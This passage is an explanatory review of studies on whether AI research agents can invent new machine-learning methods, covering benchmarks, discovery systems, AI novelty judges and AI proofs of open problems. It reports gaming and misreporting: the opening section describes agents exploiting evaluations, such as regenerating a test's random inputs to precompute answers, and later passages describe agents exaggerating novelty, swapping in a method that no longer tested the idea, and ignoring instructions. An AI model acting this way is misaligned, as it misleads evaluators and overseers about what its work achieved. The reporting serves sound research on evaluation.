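One task was close to the subject of SDPO. The agent had eight hours and one GPU to train a model with GRPO on mathematics problems that included diagrams. It could edit the training script and the reward functions. In one high-scoring solution, Opus 4.7 used all three available datasets and rewrote the reward to give partial credit. Opus 4.8 classed this solution as data and reward engineering. The agent was free to change what the model learned from, as SDPO does, but the instructions named GRPO as the method, so it had little reason to look for another.

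Agents exploited the evaluation more than five times as often as they found something new, and GPT-5.5 accounted for half of the exploits. In one task, agents had to compute the edit distance (the fewest single-character changes that turn one string into another) for a million pairs of strings as fast as possible. Opus 4.7 worked out how the test generated its random strings, reproduced all million pairs during the untimed warm-up, and looked up the answers during the timed run. A practitioner would not consider this clever trick a standard technique for the problem, so the instructions needed an explicit rule that exploits never count as new.

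### A benchmark that closes off tuning

Agents in the audit could raise their scores by any means, so it is not surprising that they mostly used known methods. Lyu and colleagues designed MLS-Bench so that inventing a method is nearly the only way to raise the score. It has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, including language models, robotics and time-series forecasting. It locks the training settings, limits model size, and lets an agent edit only a region of code just large enough to express every strong published method for the problem. The agent also receives the full code of the strongest methods that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce, so it is unlikely to win by remembering a known method. Where they shrank an experiment to save compute, they checked that the published methods still ranked in the same order.

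Each result becomes a score between 0 and 100. For a measure with no upper limit, the rule is equivalent to

S = 100 · (3ʳ − 1) / (3ʳ + 1), with r = (x − worst) / (best − worst)

where x is the agent's result, and "worst" and "best" are the results of the weakest and strongest human methods. Matching the weakest gives 0, matching the strongest gives 50, and a result halfway between them gives 27. The best human methods average 42.6 instead of 50, because different methods win on different measures of the same task.

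| | First attempt | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Best human methods | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

Agents could take up to 20 actions, including at most three tests, before submitting. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones replaced them long ago, so these scores don't show what current models can do. The models in the audit by Li and colleagues are slightly newer, and those in Epoch AI's test are newer still.

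Some models did beat the best human methods on average in individual areas. Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 to their 41.3 in optimization and theory, and 45.6 to 41.7 in robotics. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.8 to 41.3 in deep learning and tied with the human methods on language-model tasks. An agent with a higher average in an area must have beaten the human methods on at least one task there, so even these older models sometimes produced something better than the best published method they had been given.

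Experts who examined the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined pieces of the methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. New components were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why they should help. GPT-5.4 proposed the most unusual structures but tended to exaggerate how new they were. Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score, mostly did careful tuning.

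Lyu and colleagues also looked for copying in the code itself. For each run they calculated

q = Σ sᵢβᵢ / Σ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the similarity of the agent's code to human method i and βᵢ is that method's score. If the code has a similarity of 0.6 to a method that scores 50 and 0.2 to one that scores 10, q is 40. Runs with a higher q did better, and the trend was clearest for the three weakest models. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign of imitation. On its own it is weak evidence, since a real inventor would also do well to build on the strongest existing method, but it agrees with what the experts saw.

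Lyu and colleagues also gave the same models a prompt that asked for engineering improvements instead of a new method. The weaker models scored higher with this prompt. The two strongest models, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did about equally well with either prompt, perhaps because they did much the same work in both cases.

More attempts helped only up to a point. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made many independent proposals, its best score on the simpler tasks rose but soon levelled off, and on a hard deep-learning task it never matched the best human method. An evolutionary search with access to two of a task's three test settings maintained or improved its results on those two but got worse on the hidden third. If only the first two settings had been tested, the search would have seemed to discover a better method.

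### One success in fifteen

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) applied the idea of a reinvention test to five papers that had won recognition at conferences in 2025. They removed each paper's method from its code but kept the data, the evaluation and the earlier methods. The agent, which used GPT-5, had 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It could search the web as it stood in October 2024, with pages about the five papers blocked.

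The agent beat the best earlier method in one of 15 runs. The table gives the best of three runs for each task.

| Task and measure | Agent's best run | Best earlier method | Withheld method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting (accuracy) | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Tokenising materials-science text (F1) | 42.3 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| Matching images to text (recall) | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
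| Reinforcement learning (reward) | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |
| Explaining time series (version A) | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Explaining time series (version Z) | 0.525 | 0.573 | 0.602 |

The success came in the last task, which has two versions of the same measure. Compared with the best earlier method, the agent was 31% better on version A and 8% worse on version Z, which gives the average improvement of 11.5% that Garikaparthi and colleagues report. Compared with the withheld published solution, it was 27% better on version A and 13% worse on version Z. The run therefore surpassed the published solution when both versions count equally, but even the earlier method was better on version Z.

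The idea behind it was sensible. The task is to show which points in a time series led a classifier to its prediction. Explanations usually trace the score of the predicted class back to the input. The agent instead traced the margin by which that class won, averaged the result over noisy copies of the input (a known technique called SmoothGrad), and smoothed it over time. Garikaparthi and colleagues consider the combination a novel method that complements the withheld one. It would probably count as moderate on METR's scale.

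The failures had much in common. In the task about learning new classes, Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs. In all of them, the agent added small trainable matrices to the network and penalised changes to the parameters that had mattered for earlier classes. It gave these methods names such as SACL, CoSiLoRA and ELoRA, which made them seem far more varied than they were. This similarity also makes repeated runs less likely to produce a new idea. If each of 20 runs had an independent 5% chance of producing one, the chance of getting at least one would be 64%, but it is much lower when all the runs start from the same idea.

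GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a current model would probably do better. Garikaparthi and colleagues similarly found that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are also old by now, occasionally got strong results but not reliably.

### The strongest candidates

Audits of typical output can miss the best cases. Three earlier systems more plausibly found new methods, but people had defined much of the problem for each one in advance.

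In 2024 Lu, Holt and colleagues had GPT-4 write loss functions for preference training, in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*. In this kind of training, the model sees pairs of replies of which people preferred one. Let z measure how much more strongly the model favours the preferred reply than it did before training. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which falls as z rises. Lu and colleagues fixed the data, the model and the use of z, and GPT-4 only had to propose a function of z. It received each proposal's score on a chat benchmark and tried again, about a hundred times in all. They named one of the best results DiscoPOP:

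L(z) = (1 − w) · ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ) + w · e⁻ᶻ, with w = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/0.05))

The weight w switches from DPO's loss to an exponential loss as z passes zero. Both losses were known, so this is a combination, but it is an odd one because the loss rises as the model improves around z = 0, where training starts. It is 0.79 at z = −0.1, 0.85 at zero, 0.87 at 0.1 and 0.74 at 0.3. Few people would have designed such a loss deliberately. The maintainers of TRL, a widely used open-source library for post-training, added DiscoPOP as an option, though DPO remained the usual choice.

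*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), describes DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind system that learned a reinforcement-learning rule without using a language model. The researchers chose the games, the aim of high reward and the kinds of output that each game-playing agent computes, including some predictions to which they assigned no meaning. A second network then learned, from the experience of many agents, what targets these outputs should move towards. The rule it learned from 57 Atari games beat the published human-designed rules on those games and worked well on games it had not trained on.

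DiscoRL is the closest of the three to conceptual innovation, because the system itself determined what the agents should predict and learn from. But the rule it found consists of a network's parameters. DeepMind has released it for researchers to run, but they cannot easily extract the idea and apply it elsewhere. The rule has not replaced hand-written algorithms such as GRPO in the training of language models.

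AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, has had the most practical use. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues in the 2025 paper *AlphaEvolve*, people supply a starting program, mark the parts that may change, and write a second program that scores each version. Gemini models propose edits, and an evolutionary process keeps the promising ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49 (7 × 7). It did this by rewriting a gradient-based search program, including its loss and optimizer. It also wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It sped up part of Gemini's training as well.

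The matrix procedure was new in Boden's historical sense, and Google has used the scheduling rule in production, but both solve well-posed problems. Of the three systems, the one whose results people have used most changed the underlying concepts least.

The 2026 cases are smaller. They are the time-series method from ResearchGym and the three solutions that survived the audit by Li and colleagues. The evidence for each comes from a single task, so it is too early to ask about adoption.

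AI can find new methods. DiscoRL's rule and AlphaEvolve's matrix procedure are plainly new, but people decided where to look. Lu and colleagues had already decided that the loss was worth changing, and Oh and colleagues had decided the same about the targets. An agent in InnovationEval had to decide for itself where to look.

### Who can judge novelty?

These findings depend on someone's judgement of what counts as new, and increasingly that judge is a language model. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the research institute Ai2 and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tested six models as judges of novelty. Ai2 has a practical interest in whether models can judge novelty, because it builds systems that generate hypotheses and theories (Wiggers, 2026, *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*).

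The test used papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and their reviews. A paper counted as novel if the conference accepted it, its ratings were in the top tenth of its area, most reviewers praised its originality and none disputed it. Papers at the opposite extreme counted as less novel. The judges saw only abstracts, with experimental results removed. Sternlicht and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ideas in a single attempt, and assumed that these were less novel than the top papers. To check this assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs of human and AI ideas without knowing which was which. The professor judged the human paper more novel in all 30 pairs, including 25 that the best AI judge had got wrong.

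The AI judges were very sensitive to wording. One prompt said that reviewers at a top conference had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. When Sternlicht and colleagues deleted the sentence about the reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with an AI-written idea fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and it changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. These reversals reveal errors even if the labels are wrong, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair cannot both be correct.

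On human papers, the same deletion changed GPT-5.4's results by only about 7 points and Opus 4.6's by 21. Testing the judges on those papers alone would not have revealed the problem, and GPT-5.4 would have seemed the steadier judge.

Giving the judges related papers helped little and sometimes made their judgments worse. One judge had agreed with the reviewers that an idea joining two concepts was novel, but after reading two papers that each contained one of the concepts, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing concepts. By that standard, SDPO would not be novel either. A judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited literature searches did worse than Opus 4.6 with just five related abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Two tools made specifically for judging novelty also did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

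Other studies found different faults in AI ratings of novelty. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) had six models rate research ideas from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel) and compared their ratings with human experts'. The models were off by about one point on average and mostly answered 3 or 4. They rarely identified the ideas at either end of the scale, which are the ones an audit needs to find. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* reports that AI judges consistently gave high novelty ratings to research questions written by AI.

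In the audit by Li and colleagues, Opus 4.8 had a somewhat different job from the six judges. It is a newer model, and it worked from finished code and a description of the standard technique. Its strict instructions probably helped too. Sternlicht and colleagues found that removing a warning against trivial novelty made every judge worse at comparing human and AI-written ideas. But a strict judge will classify truly new methods as stacking when it is uncertain, and the manual review could not catch that error.

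Human judges have biases and disagree with each other. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected ratings of AI-written ideas from 6,749 scientists and found that they favoured ideas resembling their own. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety proposals was better, not which was more novel. After letting the researchers discuss their disagreements and keeping only confident answers, they estimated that another researcher would still agree with only 77% of the results. Fable 5 agreed with 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

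Expert time need not be a major obstacle. The professor in the Ai2 study took about ten minutes for each of 30 pairs. At that rate, reading all 252 solutions in the audit would take 42 hours. Code takes longer to read than abstracts, perhaps several times as long, but a few weeks of an expert's time would have added little to the roughly $100,000 that Li and colleagues spent on running the models.

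## Do agents fail at having ideas, running experiments or judging results?

When an agent submits a combination of known techniques, it may have had no better idea, had one but failed to make it work, or dropped one after a misleading first result. The submission looks the same in each case, but each would need a different remedy. A lack of ideas can't be the whole problem, since Fable 5 fell short of SDPO's published score even when it had the paper.

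### Ideas that stay close to their sources

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 AI-written ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. They used five ways of prompting or organising agents, each with five language models. Every idea started from five related papers (the seed papers), and most of the agents could search for more. All the prompts asked for novelty, and one asked for ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

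Tang and Yang then converted each idea and each human paper into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. The distances in the table are one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two works in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the seed papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
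| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas resembled each other more than human papers did, and they were closer to what the agent had read. Part of the difference probably comes from the study's design. An idea that draws on five papers tends to be nearer the middle of its research area than any one of them. The human papers in the second row are later papers that cite at least one seed paper, which a paper can do in passing while being about something else.

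Four of the five models were small open ones, but the strongest, GPT-5.4, did no better. Its ideas were on average 0.518 apart, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. How the agents were organised made more difference. A single prompt produced ideas at an average distance of 0.265 from the seed papers, while a system in which several agents discuss proposals reached 0.382. Distance is also a poor guide to an idea's worth. SDPO joined two neighbouring lines of work on distillation, so its measured distance from its sources might well have been small.

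The survey of 6,749 scientists that Evans helped to design gives a more favourable picture of some models. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the central puzzle from each of 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and had 26 models propose hypotheses. The preprints' authors then rated hypotheses about their own puzzles, and 5,259 of them gave usable ratings. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. Nineteen, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered directly. The other seven, including o1, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, reasoned first.

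The models that answered directly tended to propose the same hypotheses. The reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as the human authors', so narrowness does not seem inherent to language models. But all 26 models hardly ever proposed that an expected effect is absent. Human authors proposed this in only 0.8% of papers, but in 90.6% of those cases, no model did.

The survey is less informative about machine learning, because Bao and colleagues excluded the main repository for computing and mathematics, where papers rarely test hypotheses in this form. The scientists also knew that a model had written the hypotheses and did not rate their own for comparison, so their ratings can't show whether AI ideas are less novel than human ones.

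AI judges rated both the models' hypotheses and the human authors', and preferred the models'. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the models' hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 for novelty, compared with 4.36 for the humans'. An agent that relies on such a judge to choose among its own ideas will get little signal that it should keep looking.

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) observed what agents do when free to choose their approach. They gave four coding agents 20 published benchmarks that apply machine learning to other sciences, such as designing RNA or forecasting carbon. Each agent started from the best published model and had eight H200 GPUs for 12 hours. At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark, and Opus 4.6 improved the results by 10.4% on average.

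Nearly all the gains came from ordinary engineering. For example, Opus 4.6 cut the error on a power-grid task by 64.4% by adding the evaluation measure to the training loss, raising a constant from 0.1 to 0.3 and adopting a common learning-rate schedule. The agents also misjudged the novelty of their work and quickly settled into small variations on one approach.

Zhong and colleagues then gave the agents short guides to generating ideas and managing experiments, along with scheduled checklists. Opus 4.6's average improvement rose to 20.1%, and its proposals became more varied and more specific to each problem. Because the guides were introduced together, better ideas may not explain the whole gain. But the model was evidently capable of better ideas than its usual way of working produced. Wiggins calls this generative uninspiration.

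### Good on paper, weaker in practice

In an earlier study, experts rated AI-written research ideas above ideas from human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether that advantage would last once the ideas were carried out. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea about language processing. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written 19. The researchers each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores in the table are out of 10.

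| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, none of those differences was statistically significant when each project counted once.

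People carried out both kinds of idea, so poor coding by an agent can't explain the drop. The AI ideas were worse than expert reviewers could tell from the proposals. The result is therefore evidence about the quality of the ideas and the difficulty of judging them before anyone carries them out.

In 2025, agents that had to carry out their own ideas had more basic problems. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four projects that used Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and Claude models for coding. Three failed. In one, training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, and the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler standard algorithm that no longer tested the idea.

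Even competent execution is expensive when most ideas fail. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that generated about ten ideas to find one that worked. It also cites a system that got 21 real innovations from about 5,000 ideas, a rate of 0.42%. If each idea works with probability p, the chance that at least one of n ideas works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An InnovationEval budget allows about forty fair comparisons. The chance that at least one of forty ideas succeeds is 98.5% if each has a 10% chance of success, but about 15% if each has a 0.42% chance. The 10% and 0.42% rates come from two systems with different standards of success, so they are not comparable. Still, an agent on a fixed budget gains a lot from knowing which ideas to try first.

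Newer work revises earlier findings about execution more than those about ideas. One study shows that by mid-2026 agents could do the engineering for a whole research project, although they failed for other reasons.

### Six days on an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted to test agents on research that has no score to improve. Others had done this by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance depends partly on luck. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones accepted.

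Kirgis and colleagues devised the shadow evaluation, in which an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have seen the findings in its training data or on the web, and the graders have spent months on the question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One studied the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other presented a detector for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The detector warns when new data differ from the data the model bases its predictions on. Both agents used Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 of model use, separate credit for GPUs, access to the web, and five days, later extended to six. Each could also get reviews of its drafts from three outside AI tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished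 paper.

The personas paper scored 2 out of 6, a reject. Its grader, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The detector paper scored 1, a strong reject. Its grader, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, objected to its central inference. After trying a few signals from inside the model without success, the agent had concluded that no such signal could work.

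The personas paper scored highest on originality, with 3 out of 4. Both graders also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early approaches, so the agents started with reasonable ideas. They went wrong in what they did next. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours to explore three methods, but after five hours it had some basic positive results from the first and ignored the other two. The detector agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It spent its remaining time, over a hundred hours, on a paper arguing that such a detector was impossible.

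From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure:

| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what makes research publishable | Presented negative results from small, hand-picked or synthetic data as substantial findings |
| Uncreative responses to flaws in the research design | Met criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats |
| Ineffective backtracking from dead ends | Reran and extended experiments but never restarted the project |
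| Poor awareness of resources | Left more than half of the model budget unspent; one agent declared itself finished seven hours early |
| Drift from instructions | Exceeded the page limit and ignored rules on how long to explore |

The agents received most of the criticism they needed. Over fifteen rounds, the subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But it listed the fatal flaws among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. It was also too lenient, usually calling a draft a "weak reject". Both of the agents' papers deserved rejection, so the study can't show whether the subagent would have recognised a good one. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier evidence that AI reviews concentrate on technical validity and cover novelty less than expert reviews do.

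The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix only one fault, in the software around the model, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted before the runs that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up their more attractive initial claims when test results contradicted them.

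Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the answers and had their own preferred approaches. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. The original authors had used far more time and computing than the agents. But the agents left some of their budgets unspent, and the graders complained about the choice of experiments rather than the number, which suggests that more resources would not have helped.

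The lead researchers are also known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that this could influence the work, and says they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future. They repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Sol made the opposite mistake with its budget and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on moving between hypotheses. It found data with a real rather than artificial shift, but its experiments were again too small and its paper contributed nothing new.

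The collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became locked into an approach and could not use the feedback. Poor judgement seems the better explanation for the first day, when the agents had reasonable hypotheses but discarded them on weak evidence. *Agon* (2026), which describes another autonomous research system, reports the same habit of abandoning an idea after one negative result. Later, the agents also struggled to come up with good ideas. Africa noted during the personas project that each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, its next one was narrower and duller.

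### Beating experts on a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found much better judgement in a different setting. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark measures the last two with eight tasks, such as selecting pretraining data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The tasks are new and secret, so models can't have trained on them.

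TasteVal divides the work between two agents to separate experimental design from coding. The Researcher, the model under test, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports the results. The Researcher never sees the code and can't run any of its own. Two AI monitors check the messages in each direction to keep the roles separate. A model that codes poorly but has good experimental judgement can therefore still do well. The division doesn't seem to hold models back, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well as a single agent doing both jobs.

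For comparison, 24 human experts also acted as Researchers, with the same Coder and the same limit of 40 GPU-hours. Many had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each was paid to study the relevant literature first, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used only the best attempt at each.

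The main result is a compute multiplier,

m = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

where s is the final score of whichever run did worse. The better run's C is the number of GPU-hours it took to reach s, and the worse run's C is its whole budget. If the model needs 20 hours to reach the score where the expert finished after 40, m is 2. If the model finishes at a score that the expert had passed after 10 hours, m is 10/40 = 0.25. A geometric mean combines the results, so a multiplier of 8 on one task and 0.5 on another would average 2.

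Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. The estimate is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Opus 5 and then convert the result into human terms. But the whole interval is above 1, and the experts are a demanding standard. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

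The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models have therefore improved recently mainly by reaching a good result with less compute.

Even the best models were worse than the strongest experts at judging whether an improvement was real or just noise. Those experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely reran an experiment with a different seed.

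Success on TasteVal did not require invention either. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 classify 540 of the models' submissions by comparing them with the literature, and it found none with a new structural component. The human submissions also had none. Of these, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified a published component. Opus 5.5 therefore beat experts who were also doing optimisation-style work.

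### What a fixed problem supplies

Opus 4.8 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't explain their contrasting results. It wrote the two papers that the original authors rejected, but on TasteVal it was roughly as efficient as the best experts, with a multiplier of 0.84 (interval 0.45 to 1.78).

On TasteVal, people had already chosen the problem, made sure that a solution far better than the starting point was possible, and supplied validation data that resembled the final test. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, so the Researcher could soon see from a disappointing score that it had made a poor choice and try something else. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide for themselves which data were representative, how large a test should be and what would count as an answer. They had no score from which to tell that a hypothesis had failed only because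 the test was too small, and an early mistake of that kind could shape the rest of the project.

A high compute multiplier also helps little if a researcher already has enough compute. Both agents in the shadow evaluations stopped with money left, and running the experiments they chose twice as efficiently would have led them to the same unsuccessful results sooner.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the score. In altered versions of four tasks, the Researcher had no validation data or information about how the final score worked. Both models usually built their own tests instead. Opus 5 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the final score poorly. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was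 statistically significant. The human experts could see the score, so the lower figures understate how well the models would compare with people under the same conditions.

Baig and colleagues likewise distinguish taste in easy-to-verify research from taste in hard-to-verify research. They doubt that training a model on one hard-to-verify benchmark would carry over to others.

Sol and Fable 5 did badly on InnovationEval even though, like TasteVal, it had a fixed problem and a score. This is probably because its human result is harder to match. On TasteVal, the human result comes from one person with 40 GPU-hours, and a good combination of published components can beat it. On InnovationEval, it comes from a method that a team developed over months and that others then judged worth using as a target. An agent can be better than experts at choosing the next experiment and still never try the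 one idea needed to match that method.

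## Do AI proofs of famous open problems show that AI can invent methods?

Between September and November 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. These problems would seem to need the kind of new idea that Sol and Fable 5 failed to find in InnovationEval. The argument from the proofs to AI invention has two premises:

1. Nobody can solve certain well-posed problems (those with a fixed goal, fixed moves and a fixed test of success) without a new method.
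2. AI has solved such problems.
3. Therefore, AI can invent methods.

The first premise is hard to establish for any particular problem, because known techniques might have been enough even if people failed to solve it for decades. But the argument needs only a weaker premise. If an AI system's proof contains a new method that nobody gave it, the system invented a method, even if some other proof could have done without one. The argument therefore depends on whether experts find such methods when they read the proofs.

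### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002, concerns systems of equations of the form

xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ (mod p)

where "mod p" means that counting returns to 0 after p − 1. Take p = 5 and the equations x₁ − x₂ = 1, x₂ − x₃ = 2 and x₁ − x₃ = 4. The first two imply that x₁ − x₃ = 3, so at most two of the three can hold. When all the equations in a system can hold together, solving it is easy, because choosing one value determines the values linked to it. The conjecture says that a little inconsistency ruins this. If 99% of the equations can hold together and p is large enough, even finding values that satisfy 1% of them is NP-hard. This means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve tens of thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

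OpenAI released an AI proof on October 6, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, read it that night. Her husband published her messages about it in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She found the paper nearly unreadable without AI help, but wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code".

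A code in this sense turns a short message into a long string, so that a test can detect most invalid strings by reading only a few positions. Researchers use such codes to translate a known hard problem into a system of equations. Moshkovitz spent the following weeks studying the proof with Khot and other specialists. *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a talk in which Moshkovitz still identified the innovation as a new code, now described as "Hadamard with a noise test".

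The Hadamard code is old. For every subset of the message's bits, it records whether the number of ones is odd or even. A noise test picks a subset, changes it slightly and checks whether the two entries agree. If each bit has a 1% chance of entering or leaving the subset, and the message contains k ones, the entries agree with probability

(1 + 0.98ᵏ) / 2

This is 99% for a single one but only 57% for a hundred, so the ordinary Hadamard code does badly on such a test. Combining the two therefore takes more than pairing a known code with a known test. Moshkovitz described the construction as recursive and unlike the codes specialists normally use.

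The proof also relied on earlier human work. Moshkovitz's talk covered established ideas for an hour before turning to the new construction, and the code has to fit into a larger argument of a familiar type. Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students were close behind, having proved a weaker related result, the 4-to-1 games conjecture. They rushed to publish after hearing rumours of OpenAI's result, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts. They had used a new code of their own, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). As with SDPO, several groups were near the same kind of idea at once. Even so, this is the clearest of the three cases, because a specialist who studied the proof for weeks still thought its central object was new.

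### Old tools for the permanent

In the second case, AI found a route that people had missed, but much of it runs through familiar ground. The problem compares two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, both formulas add up every product that takes one number from each row and each column. The determinant gives half of these products a minus sign. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but the minus signs allow so many cancellations that a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

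In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is none. The class VP contains the formulas that a computer can build with a number of additions and multiplications no greater than some fixed power of the table's size n. VNP contains the permanent and many similar formulas. The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, which says that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast algorithm.

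Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI proofs on November 23, both with Lean versions. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent requires at least

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

operations for some constant c. To see why this exceeds every fixed power of n, take c = 1 and log n = 1,000, with logarithms to base 2. The bound is then 2^10,000, or n¹⁰, and the power keeps rising as n grows. But the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the proof leaves a huge range of possibilities open.

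Fortnow explains that the proof uses a variant of a tool by Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases. A rank argument handles one case and diagonalization handles the other. Diagonalization, which dates to the 19th century, constructs something that differs in at least one place from every item on a list. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls it "the oldest trick in the book". As far as he could tell a day after the release, both companies' proofs perform a "highly nontrivial" compression and then diagonalize.

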